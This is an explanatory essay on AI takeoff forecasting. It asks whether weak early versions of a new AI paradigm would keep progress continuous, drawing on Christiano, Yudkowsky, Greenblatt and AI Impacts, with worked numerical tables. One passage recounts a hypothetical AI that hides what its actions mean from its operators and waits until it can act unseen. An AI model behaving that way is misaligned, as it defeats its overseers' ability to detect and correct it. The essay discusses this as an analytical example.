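# Would early partial versions of a new AI paradigm make takeoff smoother?

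## The claim, and what would count as a break in the trend

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) mostly fit a trend to how the best systems have improved over several years, then extend it. Nearly all the systems in recent forecasts are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. The most capable future systems may be based on something else, in which case a trend fitted to LLMs could be a poor guide.

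One argument holds that the past trend in AI progress would remain a decent guide even if a new paradigm emerged. The new kind of AI would first appear in weak, incomplete versions, and developers would combine these with their existing models. Overall progress would then stay near its earlier course or depart from it without a sudden jump. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the argument this way in 2025, building on Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on how abruptly advanced AI is likely to arrive.

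### Takeoff, and why forecasters extend trends

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. AI Impacts, a research group, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence to an overwhelming one. The two milestones usually used are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the full range of human intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which does that work much better and faster than people.

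How gradual a takeoff is determines how much warning people get. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why this matters in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If AI improves gradually, people can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to act, though no single actor controls the outcome. If it improves suddenly, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, and whoever builds the first such system may control what follows.

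Forecasters rely on a few kinds of data. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test problems, and the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It helps forecasters because developers must plan and pay for it in advance, and because scaling laws, which are fitted formulas, relate a model's performance to its compute and data. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, observes in its textbook that each new language model tends to be somewhat better than the last at tasks like coding and mathematics, and that researchers can roughly predict the pattern of improvement.

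None of this requires the method to stay the same. Benchmarks score systems the same way regardless of how those systems work, so a trend in the best available score can continue when the method changes. People disagree about whether it would continue through a large change.

### How new is a new paradigm?

A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a basic learning algorithm and a way of turning compute and data into ability. In practice people stretch the word a good deal. Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), lists these landmarks on the road to current LLMs:

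- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of artificial neurons
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data
- 2017: the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human ratings shape a model's answers, and with it the chatbot
- 2024: chain of thought and test-time compute, which let a model reason at length before it answers

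Any of these could pass for a new paradigm. Alexander treats them as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back the common ancestor of LLMs and AGI is. Researchers disagree about that, and some expect LLMs to reach AGI without a new paradigm. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects a brain-like algorithm that would go from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little further research. Alexander thinks a new paradigm could arrive soon enough to cause little delay, and that it would most likely continue progress from where LLMs stop, at the same rate.

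Greenblatt and Byrnes, whose disagreement matters most for this topic, also draw the boundary of a paradigm differently. Greenblatt places LLMs and MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind built in 2019, within a single machine-learning paradigm. Byrnes regards the two as wildly different, at least for the purpose of making AI safe. Where the boundary is drawn affects which past cases can be used as evidence. Test-time compute is a recent case with good data from before and after the change, but only if it counts as a new paradigm. If the word is reserved for a replacement of deep learning, the LLM era offers no case, because every trend of that era lies inside deep learning.

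### Jumps, kinks, speed and surprise

Arguments about takeoff often confuse four properties of progress. Imagine an index of AI ability that now stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. The table shows several ways the index could continue. All of them assume this past growth except the fast series, which has always risen by 50 points a year.

| Series | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
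|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Jump | 100 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 190 | 200 |
| Kink | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Fast but steady | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
| Hard to predict | 100 | 103 | 120 | 126 | 140 | 150 |

A jump is a sudden rise in level. The index gains 60 points in one year, equal to six years of progress at the old rate, and then resumes its former slope. A kink is a lasting change of slope with no sudden change of level. The index now gains 20 points a year, so after the first year it is only 10 points above the old trend. By the fifth year both series are at 200, but the kink gives more warning because observers have several years in which progress is visibly faster than before but has not yet gone very far.

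Speed is separate from smoothness. The fast series has neither a jump nor a kink, yet it covers in two years what the old trend would cover in ten. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, which AI Impacts quotes, concern only speed: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers used "slow" for takeoffs that are merely smooth, and the essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that this is misleading. A smooth takeoff may well finish sooner, because AI contributes to AI research throughout. One commenter on the essay gave a numerical example. If superintelligence takes a training run of 10^34 FLOP and the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33, progress could follow compute perfectly smoothly and the two events might still be only a year apart.

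How well people predicted the progress is a separate question. In the last row of the table, the yearly gains are 3, 17, 6, 14 and 10 points. They average 10, so the old trend gives the right answer for year five, but a forecaster who expected 10 points each year would have missed by 7 in each of the first two years. People can also be surprised because they were watching the wrong measure. Alexander, explaining the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and Christiano's main opponent on this subject, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. Society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the growth rate is the same.

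### Measuring a jump in years

Points on an index mean little outside that index, so some common unit is necessary. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* supplies one, which the group developed for a survey of past technologies. It expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years elapsed

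In AI Impacts' worked example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Many trends in computing are exponential, and for those the calculation uses growth factors. If a metric that doubles every year rises eightfold in one year, it has made three years of progress in one, and the jump is two years. AI Impacts classes jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of more than a hundred years as large.

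The earlier rate is partly a matter of judgement, because researchers have to decide whether past progress looks linear or exponential and when the relevant trend began. AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row, beginning with the third. It does not count progress that only catches up after a long standstill as a jump. It labels a jump "robust" only if the jump clearly departs from an established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

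The choice of metric needs equal care. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside cases in which a metric rises from zero for the first time. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world made infinitely many years of progress, but the jump was unimportant. The group argues that if a new technology does something important, it should also move some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This rule makes sense for AI, where a real break would be a leap in a broad measure that developers were already working hard to raise. Being the first system of its kind is little evidence of such a break.

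The ten-year threshold fits AI less well. In computer chess, AI Impacts finds a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of earlier progress, too small to count as "substantial". But many takeoff forecasts span less than a decade in total, and a five-year jump would make them badly wrong. The same gain also counts as fewer years of progress on a steeper trend. A gain of 60 points in one year is a five-year jump on the old trend in the table, but only about ten weeks of progress on the fast series.

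### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output rather than any measure of AI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a single year. He also expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now grows by a little under 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. Even in a "slow" takeoff, therefore, the most extreme phase would follow several years of record growth in the world economy. Christiano put the chance that a takeoff would fail his test at about one in three.

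He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished thing, and that a slightly worse AGI would already change the world almost as much. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky rejected the inference from an AI's abilities to its economic effect. He argued that regulation and slow adoption could keep the effects of weaker systems out of economic statistics, so that output stays on trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore such obstacles arrives.

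The test can also fail because AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect total output noticeably until late, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI accounts for 2 per cent of output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output rises by about 21 per cent in the first year and then multiplies by about two and a half in the second. Over the four years before that second year, it grows by only about 35 per cent. Output therefore doubles in one year without first having doubled over four, even though AI's own growth rate never changed. So although the test is a good measure of how much notice the wider world would get, it is not a reliable way to tell whether a new method broke the trend in AI's abilities.

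### Greenblatt's version of the claim

Greenblatt wrote his version in reply to Byrnes. He argued that a weaker form of a much more powerful paradigm will exist before anyone has the complete form, for instance because developers have not yet found the most efficient algorithm. People might at first combine it with LLMs or other techniques, so that progress stays roughly continuous with earlier trends. The new paradigm would then need a reasonable amount of time to pass through the human range, the span of ability between an unskilled person and the best human experts. He expects this to happen first with massive compute. He predicts that someone will use a large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming graphics card.

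The argument rests on four premises:

1. A weaker version comes first.
2. Developers notice it and fund it before it leads.
3. They combine it with existing models.
4. It takes time to climb through the human range.

Greenblatt leaves the premise about notice and funding mostly implicit, since he expects developers to pursue an early version for its earlier returns. It still needs stating, because a weak version that sits unread in a small group's files would not affect a public trend. If no weaker version exists, there is nothing to fund or combine. If combination fails, a new method has to overtake LLMs by itself, which could still produce a kink rather than a jump as long as its climb is gradual. A very quick climb is more damaging to the claim, because developers could notice a method early, fund it and build it into their models, and it could still cross the whole human range in a few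 weeks.

Greenblatt allowed that a large paradigm shift might make progress substantially faster or bend the trend, though he did not think it had to. A bend is therefore compatible with his claim, but a large jump in a broad measure of ability would count against it. A steep enough bend can be hard to tell from a jump. If the slope of the index in the table rose tenfold, the next yearly reading would be 200 and the formula would give a nine-year jump, but monthly readings would show a steep, continuous climb. Whether that counts as smooth depends on how many readings fall between the first departure from the old trend and superintelligence.

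## Why a weaker version should come first

Greenblatt's first premise, that a weaker version of a new paradigm will exist before the complete one, goes back to a general argument about technology that Christiano made in 2018. The economist Robin Hanson had defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008, but he expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since moved much faster than brain uploading, and Christiano took over as the main defender of the gradual view, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

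Christiano's argument applies to almost anything people try to build. It has three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of the thing is easier to work out than the thing itself.
2. Many people are trying to build it.
3. The slightly worse version is almost as valuable.

If these conditions hold, somebody will build the worse version first. For AI, Christiano expected that a system slightly worse than a superintelligence would also transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

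The same reasoning applies to the worse version, which has a slightly worse version of its own. The argument therefore implies a series of systems leading up to the finished one, but not how much time separates them. Christiano tried to settle the timing with an economic argument. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AGI that could only transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes half as much training gives roughly half as much ability, which is the point in dispute.

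### How the premises fare for a new kind of AI

A system can be worse because it lacks a component, or because it has every component but uses far more compute than it should. Wasteful early versions are common in computing. In the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano said that almost any task is first possible only with a great deal of compute, and then takes less as the technology improves. Greenblatt expects a brain-like paradigm to develop the same way. An early form might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would take a while to remove that inefficiency.

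It is less certain that a version missing a component would be useful at all. Christiano discussed one candidate for such a component, which he called universality. Given enough time, a universal AI could learn whatever it needed on its own, while an AI below the universality threshold would always get stuck somewhere. If universality came suddenly and late, the last step to AGI might be very large. Christiano answered that designers who find universality so valuable will try to get it as early as possible, even if that means sacrificing speed or spending more. The first universal AIs would then be slow, expensive and fairly weak.

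Yudkowsky thought this was quite plausible as a description of the first universal AI, but he objected to what Christiano inferred from it. A developer excited by such a result might put a hundred times more compute into the project, and the argument does not establish that the next stage would then take years. Even if the first universal AI was weak in one respect, it might be far ahead of early humans in others from the day it became universal. For example, it might be able to write code, do precise arithmetic and access its own workings, which early humans could not do when they began to think in general terms.

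The premise that many people are trying is easier to defend for AI as a whole than for one particular method. Christiano estimated in 2021 that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected that to grow to trillions before anything extreme happened. He also thought people can improve a neglected technology faster than one that has already received heavy investment. This was part of his explanation for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Work on computer Go had gone from single programmers to a large, well-funded team, so he thought a sharp gain was unsurprising. He admitted that he did not know the history in much detail and that his explanation was closer to a prediction than an established finding.

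A new paradigm might resemble computer Go before DeepMind more than today's AI industry. How crowded a field looks depends on how broadly one defines it. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working seriously on heavier-than-air flight, but many had worked on balloons and airships. Similarly, thousands of people could be improving LLMs while a handful explored the method that eventually replaced them. The second premise would then hold for AI as a whole but not for the new method, at least until someone outside the small group took an interest. Yudkowsky doubted that a slightly worse AI would attract that interest. He said that one can often find a precursor in hindsight, but that it was not the result that led a board of directors to spend $100 million on scaling up.

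Christiano accepted that his expectations depend on people using the AI they have. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day began to. The same would presumably apply to a new paradigm that developers held back or ignored for some years and then adopted with all the compute they had.

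### Yudkowsky's objection that a precursor may not matter

Yudkowsky replied mostly to the third premise. He granted that some precursor nearly always exists, but he objected that such a claim can be true without being "the relevant kind of truth". An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but those prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower.

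The reactor shows how a small difference in design can produce a large difference in output. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. Yudkowsky compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by only 0.2 per cent. If a reactor starts with a thousand neutrons, after ten thousand generations it has practically none left with the lower factor and about 22 million with the higher one.

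He offered this as a model of AI that improves itself, in answer to Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be a month, or an hour. Christiano responded by considering people and AI together. In his illustration, AI at some point makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive. Doubling that again might take another six months, then three months, and so on. On this view, the reactor is an imperfect comparison, because neutrons below the threshold die out, whereas AI research without much help from AI continues at the pace of the people doing it. AI would overtake them when it contributed about as much as they did. But if each doubling took half as long as the one before, as in Christiano's illustration, the whole series would be over within a year.

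Yudkowsky's examples distinguish between a system's technology, its abilities and its effect on the world. Christiano's third premise needs all three to move more or less together. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 per cent of the finished system's intelligence. He said that AlphaGo contained only a small amount of innovation relative to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Systems with nearly the same ability can also have substantially different effects. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them. Yudkowsky also imagined an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what its actions meant from its operators. It would wait, while an AI that could hide everything would act. An outside observer would see no difference between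 the less capable AI and a harmless one until the more capable AI arrived.

He also asked for examples of a cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled 10 per cent as many transactions, and of an earlier company that had 95 per cent of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

Some of these cases are more relevant to a new AI paradigm than others. Amazon and Bitcoin are weak evidence because customers tend to gather around one shop or one currency, so a slightly worse shop can be perfectly usable and still lose most of its customers. AlphaFold is more instructive, but it partly supports Christiano, since anyone following protein prediction could see an earlier, weaker version, though that version lacked practical value. The aeroplane and the reactor are Yudkowsky's best cases because each has to pass a threshold to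 work at all. An aeroplane that generates slightly too little lift stays on the ground.

Christiano replied that people usually build a first version before it is good enough to matter very much. He and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing computer code. Yudkowsky saw it as a sudden arrival at a surprisingly high level, since he thought the next-best coding assistant had not been useful. Christiano agreed that it was a far better demonstration than anything before it, but he did not think Codex was useful yet either. He expected such models to improve fairly smoothly with each doubling in size or each year of research. On this account, the important question is how capable a new kind of system is when it first works. If it first works somewhat before it is good enough to be a very big deal, people see its importance grow as others improve it.

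Much therefore depends on how long before the stronger version the weaker one appears. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's readers hear "five years before" when the argument would be equally true of five days. His complaint is fair, because the three premises establish that the weaker version comes first but not by how long. The argument about raising money does imply a length of time, but only if ability rises smoothly with spending. A weak version that exists for three years is much more useful to a forecaster than one that exists for a week, and Christiano's general argument is consistent with both.

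### One algorithm, starting high and payoff thresholds

AI Impacts collected the arguments it could find for a sudden leap around the development of AGI and responded to them. Several of these arguments amount to the claim that no useful weaker version will exist.

Intelligence might come down to a single algorithm. People can find a simple algorithm in very few steps, perhaps in one, and if it is also valuable, each step could bring huge progress. AI Impacts lists some reasons for suspecting that intelligence is simple. Evolution found it relatively quickly. Some people also think that Go requires basically the same mental moves as a large class of intellectual work, so that only a way of navigating between contexts would have to be added. Deep learning may also already be the algorithm, in which case mostly hardware and adjustment remain.

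AI Impacts answered that society has invented many simple things, but large jumps in technology are rare. Simple inventions may be more likely than others to cause a jump, but the chance would still be low. The group said it would change its mind if someone gave a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple for an invention and showed that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Greenblatt has added that a simple idea can take a long time to make work. He thinks a guide of about 30 pages could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet the present models took many years of research. If a short description were enough for a sudden leap, LLMs should have produced one.

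A new technology can have a large value on some measure when it first appears, an argument AI Impacts calls "starting high". The first aeroplane was slow and flew only a short distance, but it was already about 40 feet wide. The width of flying machines did not grow gradually from near zero. The first AGI might also start high, on a measure that matters more than wingspan. AGI would be an unusually new kind of thing, and a fully developed AGI would far exceed present abilities in many respects, which might suggest that even a minimal one would be powerful.

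AI Impacts answered with its rule that an important leap should also show up in broader measures. It saw no general tendency for the most important technologies to begin with the largest leaps, though it had not specifically looked for one. If an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, then people are working examples of a lesser general intelligence, which is also some evidence that a weaker version could come first.

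Some people who expect AGI to be highly capable from the start think it cannot exist in versions that work, but poorly. AI Impacts said it did not understand the basis for this view well enough to explain it. It guessed that the idea is that precursors of AGI might be progress in some sense but still be useless, just as "half of a word processor" is not a useful precursor to a word processor.

Half of a word processor can be useful or useless, depending on which half it is. A program that lets a writer type, save and print, but has no spelling checker, footnotes or tables, is half of a word processor, and people would gladly use it because the functions it does have all work. Deleting every second line of a finished program's code also leaves half of a word processor, but it won't start because it lacks pieces that all the functions need. Anyone who says that a partial AI would be useless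 has to explain why it would be like the second program.

The third kind of argument is about payoff thresholds. Boats may improve a little every year, but the first one that can reach the next island is suddenly worth much more. AI Impacts thinks there is a good theoretical reason for value for money to rise more smoothly than this suggests. Suppose guns now fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. It would be much better but also much more expensive, so neither the maker nor the buyer would see a huge leap in value for money, even though the speed of guns may well have jumped. AI Impacts did not know how well the facts support this argument in general, but it thought nuclear weapons fit.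 Their explosive power per unit of mass was far higher than earlier bombs would have led people to expect, while their cost-effectiveness was not obviously out of line.

This answer is better for an investor than for someone worried about takeoff. Technical performance could still leap, though people would pay heavily for it. If that performance is the ability to do AI research or to take over the world, smooth progress in value for money would not be much comfort. The answer also requires manufacturers to know about the threshold in advance. They can spend money on reaching 500 metres per second only if they have reason to think something special happens there, and developers of a new AI paradigm may not know of any such threshold.

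### What evolution suggests about the parts

Evolution has already produced one general intelligence, and both sides have tried to draw lessons from how it did so. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95 per cent of the relevant brain machinery but far less than 10 per cent of the effect on the environment. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it did not add very many between chimpanzees and humans, so he concludes that some fairly small change must make an intelligence much more general.

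Christiano thought this a weak guide to AI because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Qualities that aren't selected for can change abruptly as a side effect of something else, and he expected AI developers to select for usefulness directly. AI Impacts made a similar argument and added that humans might have succeeded less because of better individuals than because of better groups, through innovations such as language. Yudkowsky answered that the small change is still possible whatever evolution was selecting for. This seems right, but it shows only that a sharp rise in generality is possible, not that engineers would have to get there the same way or that nothing they built earlier would be useful.

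A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* drew a different conclusion from evolution, in support of Greenblatt. Evolution works by local search, in which small changes persist if they help, so it cannot assemble twenty parts that are useless until combined. The human brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many innovations that were individually useful, unless it is so simple that evolution found it in about one step. A partial copy of the algorithm should then be useful too.

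Another commenter pointed out that engineers might not add the parts in evolution's order. People developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked. But if somebody takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece, the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place. Researchers who study the human brain and copy what they find could be in that position, because the vital part might be the last one they look at.

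Evolution requires less of each part than the first commenter suggested. A part only has to help in combination with the parts that were there when it appeared, even if it would be useless alone. Other parts may come to rely on it later. Because evolution is a local search, there must be at least one order in which every addition is an improvement. Engineers who experiment and keep whatever raises a test score are also doing a kind of local search, and could well find such an order. The steam engine example is a greater worry for those who try to copy the brain directly.

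The first commenter also conceded that one innovation might provide most of the value, with each of the others only slightly useful, but enough for evolution to keep it. And engineers could quickly take steps that were slow for evolution. The second commenter suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights. To get from there to humans, evolution had to grow extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer, while a researcher might only have to change one number in a program and buy more processors. In that case, a weak version would exist only briefly.

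Byrnes does not think the history of the brain counts against his view. He accepts that a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he claims it will do nothing impressive, meaning nothing that LLMs and other existing methods cannot already do, until it is at most 30 person-years of research from completion. He thinks many parts of the brain are essential for general intelligence, and that an AI lacking any one of them will do nothing impressive.

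The first commenter asked why so little work should remain. The brain might use 20 innovations (a made-up number). A few of them could be enough for an early AGI, and the rest might each be difficult to find. An AI with only some of them might be general but incredibly expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled person. The genome certainly has room for 20 innovations, and the commenter thought the layered structure of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, was complex enough to involve at least six.

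*General Evolvable Brains*, an essay on Hanson's blog, describes a kind of brain in which missing parts would matter even less. Its intelligence would come from having an unusually large set of tools and some simple ways to search for combinations of them, rather than from any particular tool. With so many tools, the brain could do most tasks in many different ways. If general intelligence works this way, an AI with half of the tools would often have another way to do a task, so it should still manage many of them, though perhaps clumsily. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks that the cortex runs one more or less uniform learning algorithm and that this is the secret of human intelligence. Nobody has yet shown in a working model how the cortex works, so we can't yet tell from the brain which view is right.

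### An example with ten components

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a new paradigm has ten components, researchers find one every six months, and the finished system scores 100 on some test of ability. The table shows the score over five years under four assumptions about how the components work together.

| Components found | Years elapsed | Contributions add equally | Each missing part halves the score | All ten required | One part worth 60, found last |
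|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 30 | 0.8 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 22 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 70 | 12.5 | 0 | 31 |
| 8 | 4 | 80 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the contributions simply add, seven components give a score of 70, and people have a year and a half to work with strong but incomplete systems before the finished one arrives. Christiano describes this case, in which each version is slightly worse than the next and almost as valuable.

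If each missing part halves performance, seven components score only 12.5 out of 100, and the other 87.5 points come in the last eighteen months. This is still not a jump by the standard AI Impacts uses for exponential trends, because the score has doubled every six months from the start. A researcher who plotted it on a logarithmic scale would see a straight line and could extend it. But someone who looked at the new method only once, halfway through, would see a score of 3 out of 100 and might reasonably conclude that the method had little promise.

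If all ten parts are required, nothing works until the tenth is discovered, and no test of ability would detect the first nine. A historian could later call those nine discoveries precursors and be right, but only in the sense that Yudkowsky finds irrelevant.

In the last column the contributions also add, but one component is worth 60 points and the other nine share the remaining 40. Every component helps as soon as researchers find it, which meets the condition in the argument from local search. But researchers find the large component last, so the score goes from 40 to 100 in the final six months. Earlier progress was a little under nine points a year, so this is a jump of about six years, longer than the whole research programme. If researchers had found the large component first, the score would have reached 60 in six months and then climbed slowly, giving people four and a half years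 to get used to a system of middling ability.

Evolution rules out only the case in which all ten parts are required, and only for the order in which evolution added them. Halving is compatible with local search, because each new part doubles the score and natural selection would keep it. So the argument from evolution gives good reason to expect a partial version that does something, but much less reason to expect one that does a large share of what the finished system can do.

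The steady six-month interval is also an assumption. If AI tools sped up the research so that the last three components took a week each, even the simple additive system would go from 70 to 100 in three weeks, which would have taken a year and a half at the earlier rate. Useful early versions would still have existed for years by then, which wouldn't be true if the system needed all ten parts to work.

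Christiano's premise is therefore most likely to hold for a paradigm whose early versions have all the essential parts but are inefficient, or whose parts are each useful on their own. The more the parts depend on one another, the later a weaker version becomes useful, and the less time there is between it and the complete version.

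## What happens when a new method overtakes the old one

If a weak version of a new paradigm appears some time before the strong one, its effect on the overall trend depends on how it compares with the best systems of the old kind, which keep improving in the meantime. Christiano described how this might go in 2022, in comments on his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky.

A commenter divided technological progress into incremental improvements and "qualitatively new ideas", and thought the new ideas were much harder to predict, but did not expect them to usually cause jumps. Turning an idea into a working product takes a lot of detailed work, so the first version is probably only slightly better than the best existing technology. The trend would then change slope without jumping.

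Christiano mostly agreed, but he thought a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work just to catch up. His examples were solar power, fusion, digital computers, deep learning, self-driving cars and early automobiles. On this view, each method's performance follows its own continuous curve, and the best available performance at any time is the higher of the two. A later essay, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, describes the model as the maximum of several smooth curves. Because the curves meet where the new method overtakes the old one, progress stays continuous, although its rate can change abruptly.

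### A moderate newcomer and a steep one

On a hypothetical index, the best existing method scores 100 now and gains 10 points a year, so it scores 100 + 10t after t years. A moderate newcomer scores 40 + 30t, so it starts far behind but improves three times as fast. A steep newcomer can do nothing for the first 20 months and then gains 100 points a year, so from that point it scores 100t − 170.

| Year | Old method | Moderate newcomer | Steep newcomer |
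|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 230 |
| 5 | 150 | 190 | 330 |

Both newcomers catch up with the old method in year three, at a score of 130. Until then the old method has the best score, so the best score is the same in both cases. Someone who recorded only the best score would predict 140 for year four. The actual score would be 160 with the moderate newcomer and 230 with the steep one, so the forecast would be too low by two or nine years of progress at the earlier rate.

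Both curves are continuous, so weekly readings would show the fast-improving new method passing steadily through the scores between 130 and 230. Christiano's model therefore explains how a new method can take over without a jump, but it doesn't make the old trend a good forecast. The forecast error depends on how fast the new method improves, and the model allows any rate.

Another commenter used horses to illustrate the danger of extrapolating from the old method's progress. Breeders had made horses perhaps a quarter faster since the mid-nineteenth century, but anyone who forecast warfare or the economy by extending that trend would have been badly wrong, because cars and aircraft were about to replace horses. Christiano agreed that a faster-improving method often overtakes a slower one, but he did not see how this counted against him, since his model already includes it.

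A forecaster who also follows the newcomer can do much better. In the example, the moderate newcomer's scores of 40 and 70 are enough to predict the crossover two years ahead. The forecaster gets less warning with the steep newcomer, because its first yearly score above zero is 30 and one score isn't enough to estimate a slope. If the forecaster tested it again three months later and found a score of 55, the crossover would be only nine months away.

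One participant in the exchange who also expected continuous progress relied on this kind of tracking. The participant accepted that an unknown technology might be the one that leads to transformative AI, but expected it to start out very poor and then improve faster than the existing technology. An outside observer could then extrapolate both trends and tell, at least three years before transformative AI arrived, which technology would lead to it. This claim is much stronger than continuity. If transformative AI corresponds to a score of 200, the fast-improving new method reaches it only two years after its first nonzero score, which is too soon for three years' notice.

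### When AI speeds up its own improvement

Straight lines leave out AI's contribution to AI research. Christiano had earlier modeled this contribution with a hyperbola, a curve whose rate of growth is proportional to the square of its level. It is smooth but grows without limit as it approaches a particular date. The *Critical review* suggests combining this with the two-curve model. One hyperbola would represent AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways, such as by providing better tools, and the other would represent AI designed as well as possible to improve itself.

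Suppose the old method scores 2,000 ÷ (20 − t), where t is the number of years from now. It scores 100 now and 200 in ten years, and would grow without limit as year 20 approached. The new method scores 400 ÷ (12 − t), so it starts at only 33 but also reaches 200 in year ten. At the crossover, progress accelerates from 20 points a year to 100, and the time left before unlimited growth falls from ten years to two. Real systems would run into physical limits, but in this example a forecaster who extrapolated the old method could be right about the level of AI for ten years and still be wrong by eight years about when the explosive phase would come.

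The two sides disagree about whether the second hyperbola exists. Christiano sees nothing special about AI's ability to improve itself compared with its other abilities, so he expects it to start contributing at an ordinary pace and speed up progress gradually. The *Critical review* cites theoretical models in which strong self-improvement comes early relative to AI's other abilities and immediately becomes the main source of progress. The two-curve model fits either view.

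### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The commenter who had brought up the possibility of qualitatively new ideas was not satisfied with the claim that AI performance would grow "relatively continuously and predictably". A successor to deep learning invented tomorrow would take time to become useful, and people could adjust their forecasts meanwhile, so progress over the next year should be fairly predictable. But the commenter would not have been very surprised by such a successor within ten years, and today's trend can't be used to predict how fast performance would improve under it.

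Christiano thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but unlikely to within five. Suppose, for illustration, that a new paradigm has a 5 per cent chance of taking the lead in any given year. The chance is then about 23 per cent over five years, 40 per cent over ten and 64 per cent over twenty. The possibility therefore matters far more for forecasts of the 2040s than for forecasts of next year's models.

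The commenter also distinguished smooth expected progress from smooth actual progress. If nobody knows when a crossover will come, the average of all the possible futures is a gentle curve, because the bend comes in different years in different futures. The bend in the future that actually happens may still be sharp. A smooth line can therefore be a forecaster's best guess even if events don't stay close to it.

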